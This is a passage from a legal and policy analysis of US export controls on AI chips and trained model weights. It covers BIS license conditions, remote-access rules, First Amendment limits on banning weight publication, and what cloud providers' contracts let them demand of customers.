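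The policy statement left that advice in place and relied on older end-use rules, which require a license for almost any item if the exporter knows that it will help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that these rules could apply when an exporter knows that a data center will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve one of those purposes. The rules could also apply to a data center that already has the chips and uses them this way, and to Americans who help with the training.

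The guidance matters for weights because the need for a license depends on how the finished model will be used. That use is hard to prove for a general model, which can write marketing copy or analyze intercepted messages. Publishing the weights makes it easier for a foreign military to use the model, but a developer's intention to publish doesn't show that any particular military will. An exporter would normally need stronger evidence, such as a contract with a military institute, to have the "knowledge" that the rules require. The guidance therefore covered a few flagrant cases and didn't affect ordinary commercial training.

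### The January 2026 promise about weights

The rule of January 15, 2026, is the first US chip rule to make a buyer's handling of its trained weights part of a license application. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of nearly 16,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Before the rule, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to ship such chips to China or Macau. It now decides case by case if the exporter provides nine certifications or at least commits to submitting them before shipping. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

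One of the nine, paragraph (dd)(1)(vii), applies when the buyer or an end user rents out computing power through the cloud. The exporter must verify that "the ultimate consignee or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user" will keep military users and companies on US blacklists away from the chips. The exporter must also verify that this party will not transfer weights trained on the chips to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS", or give the barred users remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

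The condition applies only to consignees that rent out the chips. A Chinese laboratory that buys H200s for its own data center, trains a model on them and rents none of them out does not have to promise anything about its weights under this paragraph. A company like Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has also published many open models, does fall under it. The condition seems to cover such a company's own models too, because the wording includes any transfer by the consignee, not only transfers of its customers' weights. BIS has no obvious reason to bind Alibaba and leave out a laboratory that only trains models, so the gap is probably a drafting accident.

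The paragraph has no compute threshold either. A student's small image classifier counts if the student trained it on a covered chip, and so does an open model that someone downloaded and briefly fine-tuned on one. BIS thus avoided missing efficient models that would fall below a fixed number of operations, but it also covered thousands of models that pose no danger. A cloud company that followed the wording literally would have to track all of them.

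The word "or" makes even the exceptions unclear. It could mean that a transfer is allowed if either the license names the recipient or BIS approves the transfer. It could also mean that BIS must approve every transfer, including those to recipients named in the license. The first reading is more likely, because disclosing recipients would have little point if disclosure had no effect.

The list of disclosed users causes another problem, because the exporter has to list only remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or who belong to companies from one of those places. A French company that rents H200s in Shanghai does not have to be listed. But if it is left off, the cloud company seems to break its promise when it lets that company download the model it trained. The exporter can avoid this by listing every customer.

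#### Whether publishing is a transfer

The rule does not define "transfer" or mention publication. Publication could count as a transfer, because the developer makes the file available to people who download and run the model, who are end users the license does not name. BIS has also long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley. On this view, posting the weights on a public website breaks the promise each time such a person downloads and runs them.

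A developer would answer that the EAR's term for openly released material is "published", and that such material is generally outside the regulations' scope. BIS used the term when it exempted open weights in the Diffusion Rule, but left it out of the January clause a year later. The need to disclose each end user in advance also supports the usual argument that a transfer has a particular recipient.

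The case for including publication is stronger. The promise is a condition of getting the chips, so it can cover weights that the EAR would not otherwise control. The developer's reading would also let it publish a file that it could not give to one undisclosed company. Still, a company that faced penalties could reasonably say that BIS had not warned it clearly. BIS could settle the matter by adding "or publish", but this would invite a challenge over whether the government may forbid publication through a license.

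The ban on remote access does little to restrict the publication of weights. It stops a developer from hosting a model for a company on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, such as Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, which BIS added in January 2025. If the developer published the weights, Zhipu could download them and run them on its own machines, which is not remote access. Zhipu might also use the model through a third company's servers. The developer would then arguably have given Zhipu access "indirectly", but by that reasoning every open release would break the promise, and BIS would surely have said so if it meant to prohibit them all.

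#### A landlord's promise about its tenant's weights

The cloud company in Shanghai stores its customer's files, but the customer decides what happens to them and may have encrypted them. The company can honestly promise not to copy the weights or give them to anyone itself. It has much less control over what the customer does, especially after the customer has downloaded the weights.

The rule lets the exporter verify the promise "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", meaning through the company that rents out the chips. Nobody can verify a future act, so the exporter can check only that someone has made the promise. The phrase "the ultimate consignee or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user" could mean that a promise from the consignee alone is enough, although the consignee never owned the weights. If so, the clause would restrict almost nothing.

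A cautious exporter would have both the cloud provider and its customer promise not to publish the weights. The provider would put the restriction in its rental contracts, name each customer to the exporter, and agree to suspend any customer that violated the restriction. It would also report any breach it learned of, so that the exporter could notify BIS. The exporter could add a right to inspect the provider's customer list. These terms could not undo a release, but the customer would know that it might lose access to its machines, provided that the provider still wanted more American chips.

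#### Why the laboratory tests chips

The January rule requires an independent test only of the hardware. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory checks their processing speed, their memory and the speed of their connections to other chips, and it may test a sample of the batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

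Chips suit this kind of test because they exist before the export, they are in the United States, and their speed, which a laboratory can measure, decides whether the rule applies. The weights will be created months later in a Chinese data center that the laboratory cannot access. A test of the weights would also have to show who has a copy of them, which no measurement of a model can do.

The rule therefore has no separate test for the promise about weights. BIS intends to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no date for a report on the weights and gives no one the right to inspect a tenant's files. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes an application. That estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms, but it suggests that BIS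 did not expect exporters to investigate what happens to models.

#### Whether anyone has used the clause

BIS has granted licenses under the new policy. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200 chips for customers in China, but that it had not yet earned revenue from them. License applicants have therefore probably used the certification, but the approvals don't show that a cloud company has trained a model under it, or that BIS has ever authorized or refused a transfer of weights.

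Outsiders have little chance of finding out how the clause has worked in practice. Under the EAR, information about license applications stays confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS approves its release. A developer would have no reason to announce that it had received permission to share its weights, and it would have strong reason to hide a violation. BIS could publish the number of licenses that include the clause and the number of transfers it has approved without naming any company. Until it does, the clause's wording is worth studying, but the clause can't be cited as proof that such conditions work.

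### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The January rule covered chips that go to China, but not Chinese companies' rental of chips elsewhere. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers those rentals (RIN 0694-AK50, 2026 Federal Register, page 74970). It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, before the public had commented. The text uses "SI" instead of "AI" because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The BIS press release describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

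The new license requirement covers chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying its chips. If a data center in Norway bought its chips for local customers and then signs up a large Chinese one, the operator has to get a license itself, even if it was not a party to the original sale. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users.

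"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s. Running at their full theoretical speed in the usual 16-bit format, they would perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second and take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. So a Chinese developer that stays under the limit can't train a model as big as Grok 4 in any useful time. It could still match DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations in about five months at full speed, or about fifteen months at a more realistic third of that speed.

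A developer might try to split the work between providers. BIS adds together data centers that are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Two unrelated providers with 700 chips each would probably not be linked, so the developer could train one model with each or move a half-trained model from one to the other. Morrison Foerster expects this counting method to be one of the main subjects of public comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

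The rule also limits the de minimis exemption in the EAR, which usually frees foreign-made products from US control if they contain only a small share of American parts. An operator that knows of a prohibited use can't rely on this exemption, so it can't avoid the rule by putting American chips in a foreign-built server.

Data centers that were already renting this much power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license to continue. Without one, they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule presents its new control as an extension of existing ones, but Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Operators who relied on the old advice about cloud computing have a good argument that they did nothing wrong before November.

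#### What happened to the older weight rules

The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including code 4E091. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items under that code, so it no longer covers anything. Red flag 28 has also lost its purpose, since it warned cloud companies about unlicensed exports of those weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still control chips that foreign factories make with American technology, but it has given up its general control over the models that people train on them. The Commerce Department can still try to restrict an individual company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

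The January promise appears to survive the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. BIS added it in a separate rule a year after the Diffusion Rule, and it covers weights "trained on the AI commodities" without mentioning 4E091, so the repeal does not change which weights it covers. The summary of the November rule lists the main changes as controls on data centers, licenses for certain countries, tighter presumptions for chip factories and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, and it mentions no change to the H200 certifications. Exporters should still check the current text of supplement 2 to part 748 before relying on this, because the November rule amends other provisions of part 748.

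If the promise survives, the two rules are inconsistent. A cloud company in Shanghai that rents out H200s must promise not to pass on the weights. A data center in Norway that rents the same chips to the same Chinese developer may need a license. However, the summary of the November rule describes only duties about who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, and none about the trained model. Below 12,000,000 TPP, the Norwegian operator needs no license under this control, so the Chinese developer could train a modest model there and publish it.

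BIS could fix this without a new rule, because it reviews the applications one by one and can attach conditions to each license. It could approve a Norwegian data center's Chinese customer on condition that the customer keeps its weights on the operator's servers or does not publish them for a year. Such a condition would need what the January clause lacks, above all an explicit statement of whether the developer may publish the weights, and the developer's own signature.

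### Licenses for Gulf buyers

The Gulf states are the largest test of what the United States demands from friendly buyers of advanced chips. The November rule restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Microsoft also announced licenses to ship chips to its own data centers in the Emirates.

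The department said that G42 and Humain would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the licenses. The public announcements do not show whether either company promised anything about the weights of models trained on the chips. A promise not to publish weights would be awkward for both governments, because the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, is known partly for its open Falcon models, and the United States has an interest in developers building open models on American chips. A promise to keep weights away from Chinese military users would be much easier to agree on.

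The November rule adds a limit that applies whatever the individual licenses contain. A data center in Abu Dhabi, like one in Norway, needs a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company. A Gulf developer that trains a model for itself doesn't need this license, and it can let Chinese companies download the model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS regulated remote access by controlling the chips inside the data center. The Remote Access Security Act would take a simpler approach, amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, even though the item never moves. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

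The bill would give BIS a firmer legal basis than the November rule, which depends on a chip changing hands or changing use, and on someone knowing about it. If using a chip over the internet were a controlled act in itself, BIS could regulate a rental from the start, and operators could no longer rely on the 2009 advice. BIS could presumably attach conditions to a license for remote access, as it can to a license for a shipment.

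The bill would have less effect on weights. It covers access to chips and similar items and has no rule about what users may do with a model after training it. A Chinese developer that BIS allowed to rent a large cluster could still publish the weights it trained there unless a license condition prohibited it. The bill also would not affect developers that own their chips.

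## Whether a government may forbid publication through a license

BIS could add a promise not to publish weights to the next license it issues for a data center abroad. Whether the promise would survive in court depends mostly on who has to keep it, because a company in California would have several good arguments against it, while a company in Abu Dhabi would have almost none.

### How publication takes a file out of the export rules

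The EAR exclude "published" technology and software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines the term as unclassified material that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, and posting a file on an open website is enough. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the definition, one commenter called the internet clause a loophole and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS still confirmed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published material is outside the EAR.

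A developer can therefore take its weights out of the EAR by posting them, and might conclude that BIS has no power to stop it. Older versions of the rules support this conclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) excluded software that its owner had already published and software that "will be published". Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), scientists could send a paper to a foreign journal without a license, because sending it would make the results public. The current exclusion covers only what somebody "has" made available, so a file still on the developer's server doesn't qualify yet. But BIS wrote in 2016 that the new definition kept the same scope, and a court might well read the old protection into it.

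A condition on a chip license avoids this dispute because the license controls physical goods, and the buyer accepts the condition in order to get them. The EAR already allow for such promises. They exclude the results of fundamental research only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on their work for proprietary or national security reasons. A developer that agrees not to publish its weights has accepted such a restriction, so it can't rely on the research exclusion either.

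The exclusion matters more after a breach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could penalize a developer that broke its promise and posted the weights, but the weights would no longer be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, so people who downloaded them would not be breaking an export rule. There is some doubt about whether the exclusion covers models released under commercial terms. BIS officials don't count copyright as a restriction on redistribution, but the resale terms in Kimi K3's license are harder to classify.

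BIS could also amend the definition, as it did for guns. Since 2021 the EAR have covered files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), the change took effect after a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against it. Weights resemble these files because a machine can use them as they are, but the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights. The encryption rule is a milder option. Public encryption source code leaves the EAR once its publisher emails a notice, as BIS explains on its website. Under a similar rule for large models, officials would learn of a release but could not block it.

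### What Congress has authorized

BIS also needs statutory authority to impose the condition. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They conclude that a system for approving model releases would require new legislation. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that courts tend to uphold the decisions of export agencies.

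The two views are compatible. Congress plainly gave BIS power over exports of chips, and conditions on how a buyer uses them are routine. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went much further. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as novel in treating both the model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. BIS needs neither theory to put a condition on a chip license if the condition covers only models that the buyer trains on those chips. Its authority is weaker if it also demands promises about the buyer's other models.

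### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts worked out how it applies to software largely in disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either its source code or the paper describing it. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled before they ruled.

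*Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although other judges have adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it told courts to consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function. So a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on releasing them.

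In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that weights mostly aren't speech. He compares a few lines of Python, which any programmer can read, with a list of billions of numbers, which even an expert can't understand without running or analyzing the model. He says people write source code partly for other people, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. He also borrows an argument against the reasoning in *Junger* from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning everything would be speech about itself.

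Mark and Scher also liken weights to object code, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. A license condition that covered research papers or training code would therefore be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that covered only the weights.

Other writers favor more protection for models. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as editorial judgment. By that reasoning, a developer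 also exercises judgment when it decides what a model should learn and which answers it should refuse. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to look for test cases that go beyond the slogan "code is speech" and thinks it should matter that these are *language* models.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights file, but users have a claim that doesn't depend on whether anyone can read it. He accepts that the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech, since the ban would stop people from playing the game. A ban on open release might also infringe the rights of people who want to use the model. He answers that most people use models on the developer's servers and don't need the weights. Someone drafting a letter doesn't need them, but someone who wants to change how the model answers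 or keep the conversation on her own computer does. Permitting hosted access therefore makes a condition easier to defend, but doesn't remove the objection.

### Asking permission first

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. According to Mark and Scher, a government that forbids the publication of particular information has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and they expect any attempt to classify AI research to face this test. A licensing system that reviews model releases under general rules is also a prior restraint, but they think it has a better chance of being upheld, provided that it has proper procedures.

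The Supreme Court described safeguards for licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. It required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court to keep a film off the screen. The court then had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked these safeguards.

Chip license decisions are confidential, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the general statute that people use to sue federal agencies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis of the Anthropic letter plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The sample clause would be easier to defend because it has a 60-day limit for testing, an end date and published reasons for waivers. But it doesn't provide for judicial review, which BIS would need to add before using the clause against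 an American developer.

The choice of threshold also affects how strictly a court would review the license. A limit of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what a model says, and courts judge such neutral rules more leniently. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not restrict more speech than necessary. A developer could argue that a compute limit fails the second requirement because it also covers harmless models. A test of dangerous skills is narrower, but if it checks whether a model gives instructions for making a virus, a developer could object that it judges the model by its content, which normally brings the strictest review. A test of whether the model can break into a computer is easier to defend because it measures something the model does.

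A restriction's breadth could make it harder to defend under either standard. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that earlier governments targeted narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption and DVD-decryption tools, whereas some recent proposals would in practice prohibit open release of certain frontier models altogether.

### Trading a right for a license

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it is free to refuse. It therefore cannot answer these objections merely by saying that nobody is entitled to an export license and that a company that dislikes the terms can do without the chips.

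The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition, six to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may decide which activities it funds, but may not use the funding to control what a group says outside the program.

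An American company faces this problem when it ships chips to its own data center abroad, as Microsoft does in the United Arab Emirates. If the license required Microsoft to withhold models trained on those chips, the government could argue that it was only limiting how the company uses exported goods. If the license covered every model Microsoft trained anywhere, BIS would be using it to control what the company publishes in the United States. The condition should therefore cover only weights trained on the licensed chips.

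Even the narrow version has a weakness. In the 2013 case the government was giving away its own money, whereas an export license only lifts a prohibition that the government itself imposed, so a court could be more suspicious of the terms. *Snepp v. United States* (1980) favors the government. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency before publication but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement and gave the government his profits, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. But Snepp, unlike a company that buys chips, had held a position of trust with access to classified information.

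### Developers outside the United States

The HIV case returned to the Supreme Court in 2020. The American groups no longer had to adopt the policy, but their foreign affiliates did, and the groups argued that this requirement also violated the First Amendment. The Court ruled against them five to three, holding that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that an affiliate with its own legal existence can't claim the rights of its American partner.

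This ruling matters most for a weight-release condition. A developer in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi can't claim that BIS is violating its freedom of speech. An American company that trains models in Norway keeps its own free-speech rights, but a Norwegian subsidiary that does the work for it has none.

Americans who want to download the foreign model could try to sue instead, because the Constitution also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But that law imposed a duty on American readers, whereas a license condition restrains only the foreign developer, and judges have given the government more room in such cases. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist although American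 professors had invited him to speak.

Foreign companies can also argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, a claim that doesn't depend on constitutional rights. *Out of Control*, an article on the foreign direct product rule, describes such suits as unlikely to succeed because American judges defer so heavily to claims of national security.

### Information under emergency powers

Presidents impose most economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets them block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. An exception known as the Berman Amendment bars the president from regulating "directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whatever the format. The court quoted this exception in *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump*, a 2020 case about the Trump administration's first attempt to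 ban the app.

Weights could be informational materials, since people send them over the internet as a file. According to Interconnected, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell similarly doubts that courts would let the government forbid Americans to use Chinese open models, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information instead of a controlled service. This argument is weaker for companies that want to sell access to Kimi K3, because its license requires them to have a contract with Moonshot, which the government can regulate much more easily than a download.

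IEEPA's exception does not protect a buyer from a condition in a chip license, because BIS issues chip licenses under the Export Control Reform Act, which, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, has no equivalent limit. Sanctions officials also read the exception as covering only material that already exists, whereas a developer promises to withhold weights before training them. The exception would matter if the government tried to use IEEPA against Americans who downloaded a model after a breach. This is a real possibility, since Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists an emergency declaration among the measures officials floated against Chinese models in July.

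### Private contracts and official pressure

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. A compute provider can refuse to rent its machines to developers who publish their weights, just as a newspaper can refuse an article, and the developer has no constitutional complaint.

A cloud provider's release conditions can raise a First Amendment problem if officials coerce the provider into imposing them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. It said she had offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the group had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade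 companies to cut ties, but they may not threaten the companies in order to silence the speaker.

It would be hard to tell whether a Commerce Department request to a cloud company was coercive. The company needs the department's licenses to equip data centers abroad, so it might comply without an explicit threat. According to Mayer Brown, another AI developer limited a new model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request on June 26, 2026, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The developer called the step temporary and the best route to a broader launch, so it may have agreed willingly, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company that didn't agree.

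Officials have also considered formal pressure. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), one shelved plan would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Just Security mentions warning letters from financial regulators and summonses to hostile congressional committees.

Under *Vullo*, the developer could sue the officials, but the provider could still choose to keep the term. A provider that adopts such a term should therefore record its own reasons before any official contacts it.

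### A US developer in a US data center

Suppose a company in Texas wants to publish a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in an Ohio data center. No export license applies, so only its cloud contract could contain a release condition. If the contract forbids publication, the company is bound because it signed, unless officials coerced the provider into adding the term.

The government's remaining option would be a letter like the one to Anthropic, requiring a license before any foreign person receives the weights. Such a letter would be better aimed at the weights than at access to a running model because, as Rozenshtein notes, the weights are the actual technology. The company would reply that publication takes the weights out of the EAR, and that a ban on publishing them is a prior restraint without standards or a deadline. The company would probably win against an open-ended letter,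 but a short ban after a failed safety test, with quick access to a judge, would be a closer case.

Winning in court might not help a company much. If it risked penalties for every download, it would probably comply at once, as Anthropic did, and wait for a ruling. If the case took four months, open models could catch up in the meantime, and an unlawful letter would have delayed the release about as long as a lawful condition.

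### A foreign developer on exported chips

Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi buys American chips under a license that forbids it to publish a model's weights for twelve months unless the model passes a test, and it signs a promise to comply. The "published" exclusion doesn't release the developer from that promise, the First Amendment doesn't protect it, and the Berman Amendment doesn't apply to the license. The developer could argue that BIS exceeded its authority, but the license concerns chips, where that authority is strongest. The American exporter could make the same argument, but it has a good reason not to, because it needs its next license from BIS.

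The developer might try to evade the condition by sending the weights to a subsidiary in California, which does have First Amendment rights, and letting the subsidiary publish them. A well-drafted license would forbid the developer to give copies to anyone who hasn't accepted the same terms. BIS could then penalize the developer for the transfer, which happened before publication, and refuse its next shipment of chips without restricting the subsidiary's speech.

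## What a cloud provider can demand of its customers

An American developer that rents machines in the United States needs no export license for them, so a release condition would most likely come from its cloud provider. Providers already restrict what customers may do with rented machines. Whether they could add conditions on releasing weights depends on the contracts they have signed and on how much business they would lose by asking.

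### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers take on four roles. As a securer, a provider would protect its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it would note who its customers are and how much computing they use. As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether they had reported a training run above a legal threshold. As an enforcer, it would refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules.

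An executive order by President Biden had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend these requirements to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule.

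The November 2026 rule on remote access revived part of the idea. A data center operator must now find out which of its customers are headquartered in China and how much computing power it rents to them, but it doesn't have to ask what they train. With domestic customers, providers play the four roles only as far as their contracts allow.

### What the standard terms allow

Under the standard terms, trained weights belong to the customer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtains no rights to customers' content under its public agreement (last updated in June 2026) and promises not to look at that content except to run the service or obey the law. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, defines customer data in its *Terms of Service* as everything a customer uploads to the machines or creates on them, which would include a model trained there.

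Each provider also has an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. AWS bans fraud, incitement to violence, spam and attacks on computer systems, among other things. Google Cloud's list is longer and now covers AI agents. None of these policies mentions model weights. They regulate what customers do with the provider's service, and the harm from a published model that can write computer viruses would happen on other people's machines, so a developer that released one would not clearly break them.

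Providers do forbid some lawful activities, though. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits mining cryptocurrency without written permission, and an older copy of Microsoft's policy for its online services, including the Azure cloud, bans mining altogether. Providers could add a ban on publishing certain weights to such policies.

Providers have wide powers to stop serving ordinary customers. AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer is in material breach or poses a security risk to others. It can also end the agreement without cause with 30 days' notice. Under one version of its commercial cloud agreement, Microsoft can suspend a service while a customer is violating the use policy. Google Cloud added a clause on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension section of its terms in October 2024, according to its change log.

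Cloud providers' powers to investigate are weaker. AWS may look into suspected violations, but its promise about customer content would normally stop it from opening a customer's model file. CoreWeave's standard terms let it read any information it reasonably considers necessary to enforce them, but don't require it to look. Neither company's terms provide for an outside auditor.

AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version on its website, so it could quickly forbid customers to publish the weights of very large models. The ban would apply to a startup that signed up with a credit card, but probably not to anyone training a model with 10^26 operations, because customers of that size negotiate their own contracts. Google Cloud's public terms, for example, do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement (Google Cloud, 2026).

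### What the largest customers negotiate

CoreWeave has filed two customer contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with some passages blacked out. They are its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, filed the same year.

| Contract | May the provider read the customer's files? | When may it suspend service? | May it end the contract over a breach of its use policy? |
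|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Only to run the service or obey the law | At once, for a material breach or a security risk | Yes, and for any other reason with 30 days' notice |
| CoreWeave, standard | Yes, including to investigate violations | When it decides in good faith that the customer broke the policy | Yes, with a partial refund of prepaid fees |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Only to provide the service, obey the law or deal with security problems | Emergency maintenance, network security, government demands, nonpayment | Yes, if the breach is material and Meta does not fix it |
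| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Only to obey the law or a binding official demand | Binding official demands, agreed maintenance, events outside its control, nonpayment | No |

OpenAI obtained by far the most protection. CoreWeave has no right to check OpenAI's files for legal problems, and it may not collect usage statistics detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data. If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully or broke the use policy, CoreWeave could only make OpenAI cover any resulting third-party claims against CoreWeave, so OpenAI would owe nothing if there were no such claims.

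Under this contract, CoreWeave fully performs only one of the four roles, that of securer. It has detailed duties to protect its own systems and report break-ins. Its records cover little more than the performance of its service, it can't verify what OpenAI does, and it can enforce rules only when an authority compels it to or OpenAI fails to pay.

Meta accepted more ordinary terms. If CoreWeave ended the contract over a material breach, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earned by renting the servers to somebody else. On paper, CoreWeave could therefore cut Meta off without losing money, but Meta would fight the bill in court and probably take its next order elsewhere. CoreWeave's standard terms, by contrast, require it to refund part of what a small customer has prepaid.

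### Fitting a release condition into these contracts

A promise not to publish weights is compatible with all of these contracts, because a customer can own its weights and still agree to keep them private. A promise to give copies only to named recipients is also compatible, because it restricts the customer without changing the provider's duties.

In OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, a promise about releasing weights would have little force in the use policy, but breaking the same promise in an order form could let CoreWeave end the contract. The use policy is a fixed text attached to the contract, so CoreWeave can't extend it by posting a new version, and it has given up the right to terminate over the policy anyway. But a material violation of an order form, the document in which OpenAI orders a particular amount of computing, counts as a material breach. CoreWeave may terminate if OpenAI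 doesn't repair the breach in time, and an open release can't be undone. Even then, CoreWeave would have to keep the machines running for a transition period.

Meta's contract defines the use policy by its web address and attaches the version current at signing. CoreWeave could argue that later changes to the page also bind Meta. A company that had spent months negotiating would surely dispute that, so a new release condition for Meta would also belong in an order form.

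OpenAI's contract lists sections that continue after it ends, and the general duty to follow the order form is not among them. Other terms can survive "by their nature", so the parties could dispute whether that duty does. The sample clause avoids this dispute by stating that its terms continue.

Requiring OpenAI to report stolen weights to CoreWeave would only slightly extend its existing duty to report security incidents. OpenAI already has to report incidents within 72 hours, but only those that affect CoreWeave's service, systems or confidential information. If a thief copied the weights from OpenAI's own part of the system and left CoreWeave's untouched, OpenAI probably wouldn't have to report it.

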